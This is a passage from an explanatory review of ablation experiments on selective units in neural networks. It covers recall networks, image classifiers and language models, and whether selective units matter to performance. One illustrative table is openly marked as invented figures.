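Cumulative ablation removes more and more units while tracking accuracy. In a random order, the last of the three K units would be removed 151st on average, and by then the network would probably have failed for other reasons. The experimenter has to remove the K units as a group to detect this kind of redundancy.

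Experiments that remove selective units should also remove less selective units from the same layer with similar mean activations and weights, because removing a unit with large weights may harm the network more, whatever the unit responds to.

The measured effect of removing units also depends on the test inputs. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) compares removing ten "integrator" units from a language model with removing random units from the same layer. Removing the integrators did less damage overall but more at the last position in a sentence, so a test with few sentence endings would have made these units look unimportant.

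### Thirty-three lesions in a recall network

Bowers and colleagues took a serial-recall network that had learned lists from the 300-word vocabulary and lesioned, one at a time, the 33 units whose selectivity for a letter was above 0.1 in either direction. After each lesion, they tested the network on all 1,000 possible words, one word at a time.

Of these units, 29 were "on" units. Removing one made the network fail on an average of 25% of the words containing its letter and on no more than about 1% of the others. The damage varied widely between units, as these five show.

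| Unit | Letter | B-sel | Failures on words with the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | i | 0.42 | 100% |
| 183 | f | 0.36 | 81% |
| 18 | k | 0.73 | 33% |
| 56 | x | 0.86 | 0% |
| 155 | i | 0.99 | 0% |

The more selective units weren't more important to the network. The 14 on units with a B-sel of at least 0.5 caused failures on an average of 16% of words with their letter, compared with 33% for the 15 less selective ones. For the five most selective units, the average was 3%. All these units come from one network, so the lower failure rates for the more selective units could be due to chance.

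Eight on units could each be removed without causing any failures. Bowers and colleagues suggest that duplicates may explain some of these cases, since four of the eight shared their letter with another selective unit. For example, unit 152 may have compensated for the loss of unit 155. But unit 155 did not compensate for the loss of unit 152, which made every word with an i fail, so the two were not interchangeable. The other four units had no duplicate with a B-sel above 0.1. Bowers and colleagues concede that the network probably has some kind of distributed code for x as well as the selective unit.

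Of the four off units, removing the one for o made the network fail on every word without an o, and removing the one for v made it fail on 97% of words without a v. Removing either of the other two did little damage. Bowers and colleagues interpret off units as "anything-but" units that help code for all the other letters, and therefore prefer not to call them localist. But if a unit signals o by switching off, fixing it at zero would make every word look as if it contained an o. This would also cause errors only on words without an o, so the lesion results are consistent with both interpretations.

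The wider dispute over localist coding is hard to settle with lesions because the two sides expect different results. In Plaut and McClelland's example, a word unit is localist because the model loses the word when it loses the unit. Of the 29 on units, only unit 152 fully meets that standard. Bowers and colleagues reply that no biologically plausible localist theory makes a single neuron necessary, because the brain would have many neurons for each item. They argue that a unit plays an important role if losing it, one unit in 200, causes an average failure rate of 25%. On their view, damage supports localist coding, but a lack of damage doesn't count against it. To make the theory testable, they would need to say how many units code for a letter and predict what happens when all of them are removed.

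Bowers and colleagues report no lesions of the other 167 units, so their results show which words a selective unit matters for, but not whether it matters more than an ordinary unit. They also tested single words, which networks can recall without selective units, although their theory concerns lists. A better test would repeat the lesions with lists of different lengths. If the theory is right, the damage from losing a selective unit should grow faster with list length than the damage from losing a matched non-selective unit.

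### Overall accuracy and single classes

Morcos and colleagues asked whether the class selectivity index predicts how much a unit matters to an image classifier. They removed units one at a time from a small MNIST network, an 11-layer CIFAR-10 network and a 50-layer ImageNet network. (In convolutional networks, a "unit" here means a whole feature map, which applies one detector across the image.)

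In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may even be harmful, and that studying them may give a misleading picture of how networks work.

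They measured damage by the change in loss over the whole test set, which can hide a large effect on one class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues looked at each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. With 365 classes of equal size, a 23-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points.

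Removing a single unit from the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 percentage points in over half of the cases. Some drops will occur by chance when an experimenter picks the worst of 365 classes. Suppose that removing a unit randomly turns 2.5% of images from right to wrong and another 2.5% from wrong to right. With 200 test images per class, as in this dataset, the worst class would lose about 5 points. With 1,000 classes and 50 images per class, as in the ImageNet tests, it would lose about 10. The losses for youth hostels and bedrooms are too large to be explained by this noise, but a 10-point loss on ImageNet could be.

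Zhou and colleagues also controlled for the effect of picking the worst-affected class. They rotated the layer's activations at random, removed one rotated axis at a time, and rotated the activations back. Removing a real unit generally did more damage to its worst-affected class than removing a random axis did to its own. So the units in these networks carry more class-specific information than arbitrary directions.

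Removing groups of units had much larger effects. For each class, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever unit would lower its accuracy most. Removing five units this way lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by over 40, while removing random sets had a negligible effect. A small group of units can therefore be crucial to a class, but these units were not necessarily selective, because the procedure chose them by how much their removal reduced accuracy.

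In a separate analysis, Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective units did more damage to the worst-affected class but less damage overall. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the worst-affected class from a unit's selectivity scores. On units from two new networks, it was right about 38% of the time. That is far better than picking one of 365 classes at random, but they don't report how accurate it would be to always guess the most commonly affected class.

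They also found that the total size of a unit's weights predicted both kinds of damage. In the networks that Morcos and colleagues studied, selective units had, if anything, smaller weights. Comparisons that don't match units for weight size could therefore underestimate the importance of selectivity.

### The most selective class is rarely the most damaged

Removing a unit could do the most damage to a class other than the one it is most selective for. Zhou and colleagues didn't report how often this happened, so Martin tested it in a small CIFAR-10 network with 704 units and 76% accuracy. He removed each unit in turn and measured the damage to each class in two ways. The first was the share of the class's correctly classified images that the network now got wrong. The second was the class's share of these new errors across all classes.

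The table shows how often a unit's most selective class was also the one it mattered most to.

| Selectivity measure | Class that lost the largest share of its own images | Class with the largest share of all losses |
|---|---|---|
| Index | 20% | 31% |
| Precision | 17% | 28% |
| Max-info | 20% | 29% |

All three measures rated the unit with the largest effect on any class as most selective for horses, but removing it made the network miss 77% of the deer it had previously recognised. Removing the unit with the highest max-info, which was selective for cars, had no significant effect on any class. Sometimes the effect did match the unit's selectivity. The unit with the highest precision was also selective for cars, and removing it made the network miss 15% of the cars.

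Martin also tried to predict the worst-affected class from all ten of a unit's selectivity scores. By the first measure of damage, his classifiers were right 23% to 32% of the time, while a constant guess of the most commonly affected class was right 48% of the time. By the second, they were right 33% to 42% of the time, compared with 26% for the constant guess. So selectivity carries some information about what a unit does, but it beat the constant guess by only one of the two measures.

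A large loss in one class wasn't enough to show that a unit was specialised either, because units with the largest losses in one class usually had large losses in the others too (the correlation between the largest class loss and the overall loss was 0.89). Martin therefore called a unit specialised only if one class lost more than 5% of its correctly classified images and accounted for over half of all the losses. Only 36 units, or 5% of the network, met both criteria.

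He points out that these 36 units were less selective than average, with a mean max-info of 0.32 compared with 0.36 for the whole network, but this comparison mixes layers. The last hidden layer contains 512 of the 704 units and has the highest selectivity, and removing any one of its units had almost no effect. So practically all of the 36 must be in the four convolutional layers, where the mean max-info works out at about 0.28. They were slightly more selective than the average unit in those layers, by max-info and also by precision and the index.

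Comparing units from different layers may also explain part of the negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues found. Early layers have fewer units, so losing one removes a larger part of the layer, and these units tend to detect simple features that many classes share. They are therefore both less selective and more important. Comparing units within a layer avoids this problem.

Martin's results come from one network, so they can't show how much the agreement between selectivity and damage varies between seeds. They also raise a problem for interpreting single activations. The images that the network got wrong only after a unit was lesioned were spread over that unit's whole range of activations, and the network still got other images with similar activations right. The network's answer for an image can depend on a unit that the image barely activates, because the unit's effect depends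 on how its activation combines with those of other units.

### Sentiment, grammar and emotion

The best-known selective unit in a language model is the "sentiment neuron". *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) found it in a recurrent network with 4,096 units. A single threshold on its activation correctly classified 92.30% of film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all the units.

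The network does not appear to store sentiment in this one unit alone. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, report that removing the neuron hardly affected a sentiment classifier and could even improve it. A classifier that used 100 random neurons did better than one that used the sentiment neuron.

These findings are compatible. One unit was enough to classify most reviews, but it wasn't necessary because other units carried the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the network's final state was particularly sensitive to the end of the text, which makes it a weaker measure of a whole review's sentiment. However, a separate sentiment classifier only shows what information the units contain. Testing whether the network itself depends on the neuron would require removing the neuron and measuring how well the network still predicts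 text.

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) tested how removing single units affected a network's own predictions. The network had to favour the right verb form for a singular or plural subject. Removing one unit significantly reduced accuracy only for plural subjects, and removing another did so only for singular ones. In harder sentences, where a noun of the opposite number came between subject and verb, each removal brought accuracy down to about chance for the affected kind of subject. No other single unit had such a consistent effect. This is much stronger evidence of dependence than the sentiment neuron provides. It also concerns a feature that the network has to keep active across several words, although the study didn't vary how many things the network had to store.

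Other researchers remove units in order of importance. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues ranked the neurons of language networks, then zeroed increasing numbers of them from the top or the bottom of the list. They also kept only the chosen neurons and retrained the classifier that takes them as input. Retraining is a useful control because a classifier trained on all the neurons can fail when some are removed, even if the remaining ones contain enough information.

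*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) describes zeroing the top-ranked neurons for an emotion in every layer of a language model. The emotion score fell sharply when two or four neurons per layer were zeroed, then levelled off as the number rose to 128. Even two per layer is 60 neurons in a model with 30 layers. The score measures how far the model's internal state points in a direction associated with the emotion, so this test doesn't establish how much the model's writing depends on those neurons.

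### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation removes a unit from a network that has learned to work with it. It can't show whether the network could have learned the task without such units. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos addressed this by adding selectivity to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean class selectivity index

They averaged the index within each layer and then across layers, so that wide layers didn't dominate. They left out the output layer because a classifier's output units have to be selective. A network can lower its loss by making its units less selective when α is negative, or more selective when α is positive. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

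The table shows results for ResNet18, an image network, on a dataset called Tiny ImageNet.

| α | Mean index | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | No detectable difference from α = 0 |

Reducing the mean index by more than a third improved accuracy by two points. Accuracy fell below its normal level only when α went beyond −3.5 and the mean index dropped below 0.10. A smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 didn't improve, but reducing its mean index by a factor of about 20 lowered its accuracy by only about two points.

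Increasing selectivity was much more harmful. On Tiny ImageNet, even the smallest positive α significantly reduced accuracy, and at α = 5 accuracy was only about 25%. Most units still responded to at least 80% of the images after accuracy had clearly declined, so selectivity scores hadn't risen just because units had gone silent.

A network could also satisfy a penalty on selective units by moving the selectivity to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations with the highest class selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the networks had not merely moved the selectivity from units to combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the most selective combinations stayed about as selective as before. Near the output, the penalty may therefore have changed how class information was distributed across units more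 than it changed the information itself.

These experiments show that image classifiers don't need most of their usual class selectivity. They give weaker evidence about whether selectivity itself is harmful, because any extra term in the loss competes with the task, and some penalties improve accuracy by preventing overfitting. A useful control would apply an equally strong term to the selectivity of randomly rotated axes, or to selectivity for arbitrary groups of images. If that term changed accuracy just as much, the effect wouldn't be specific to class-selective units.

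### Selective units early in training

Selective units might also help a network learn and then become unnecessary. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed ResNet-50 networks through 90 passes over ImageNet. Class selectivity rose sharply in every part of the network during the first pass. Over the next few passes, it fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

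They removed units at different points in training, either starting with the most selective or in random order. In the early and middle layers, removing selective units did more damage in the first few passes than later, although one of the three groups of layers didn't show this clearly. Random removal was about equally harmful throughout training and always more harmful than selective removal, so selective units were never the most important ones in these layers. In the last group of layers, removing selective units did more damage than random removal throughout training.

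Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers, using the same loss term with α = −20. Networks penalised from the start ended up significantly less accurate than normal ones, but those penalised only from the fifth pass onwards did almost as well. Even delaying the penalty until after the first pass avoided most of the loss of accuracy.

They conclude that early selectivity is critical to successful training and that the selective units in a finished network's early and middle layers are left over from early training. "Critical" may be too strong, because when they switched the penalty off after the first few passes, the networks recovered over more than 20 further passes. Weak penalties also did little harm even when applied from the start, and encouraging selectivity early on didn't help.

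The size of the penalty makes the result harder to interpret. With 1,000 classes, a network that assigns equal probability to every class has a cross-entropy of 6.9. If the mean index were 0.3, α = −20 would add another 6 to the loss, so training would begin with two loss terms of almost equal size. The same penalty did little harm when applied later in training, so its size can't fully explain the result. But an untrained network may be more vulnerable to any strong competing objective. Applying an unrelated penalty of the same strength from the start would test this.

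Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units give the network a crude shortcut while it still behaves almost like a linear system. As evidence, they found that early and late layers represented images much more similarly at the start of training than later. This plausibly explains why the units appear when they do, but the experiments didn't vary how linear the network was.

### Why usefulness doesn't identify the cause

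A training condition can produce selective units that the network doesn't need, as the learning rate seems to have done in Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks. Showing that the network does need a unit also doesn't show why the unit formed. If removing a unit makes the network fail on every word with a K, the unit may have formed because the network had to hold lists, because the vocabulary was large, or because the unit's random starting weights already favoured K and training connected it to the right output. Removing the unit would have the same effect in all three cases.

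The image classifiers also handled one picture at a time. According to Bowers's theory, a network has little need for selective units in that situation, so the finding that classifiers can do without them doesn't contradict the theory. A relevant experiment would penalise selectivity for words and letters in recall networks and compare how much this harms recall at different list lengths. The figures below are invented.

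| Task | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 100% | 99% | 1 point |
| Lists of five words | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Single words with noisy inputs | 80% | 77% | 3 points |

The noisy condition controls for the possibility that a penalty might do more harm on any difficult task. These results would mean that selectivity is particularly useful for lists. But Martin's LSTM networks recalled long lists without selective outputs, so the actual harm could be much smaller. Even if the penalty did a lot of harm, that would show only that selective units help with lists. To find out whether lists make networks develop more selective units, we would still need to count them in the networks trained without the penalty.
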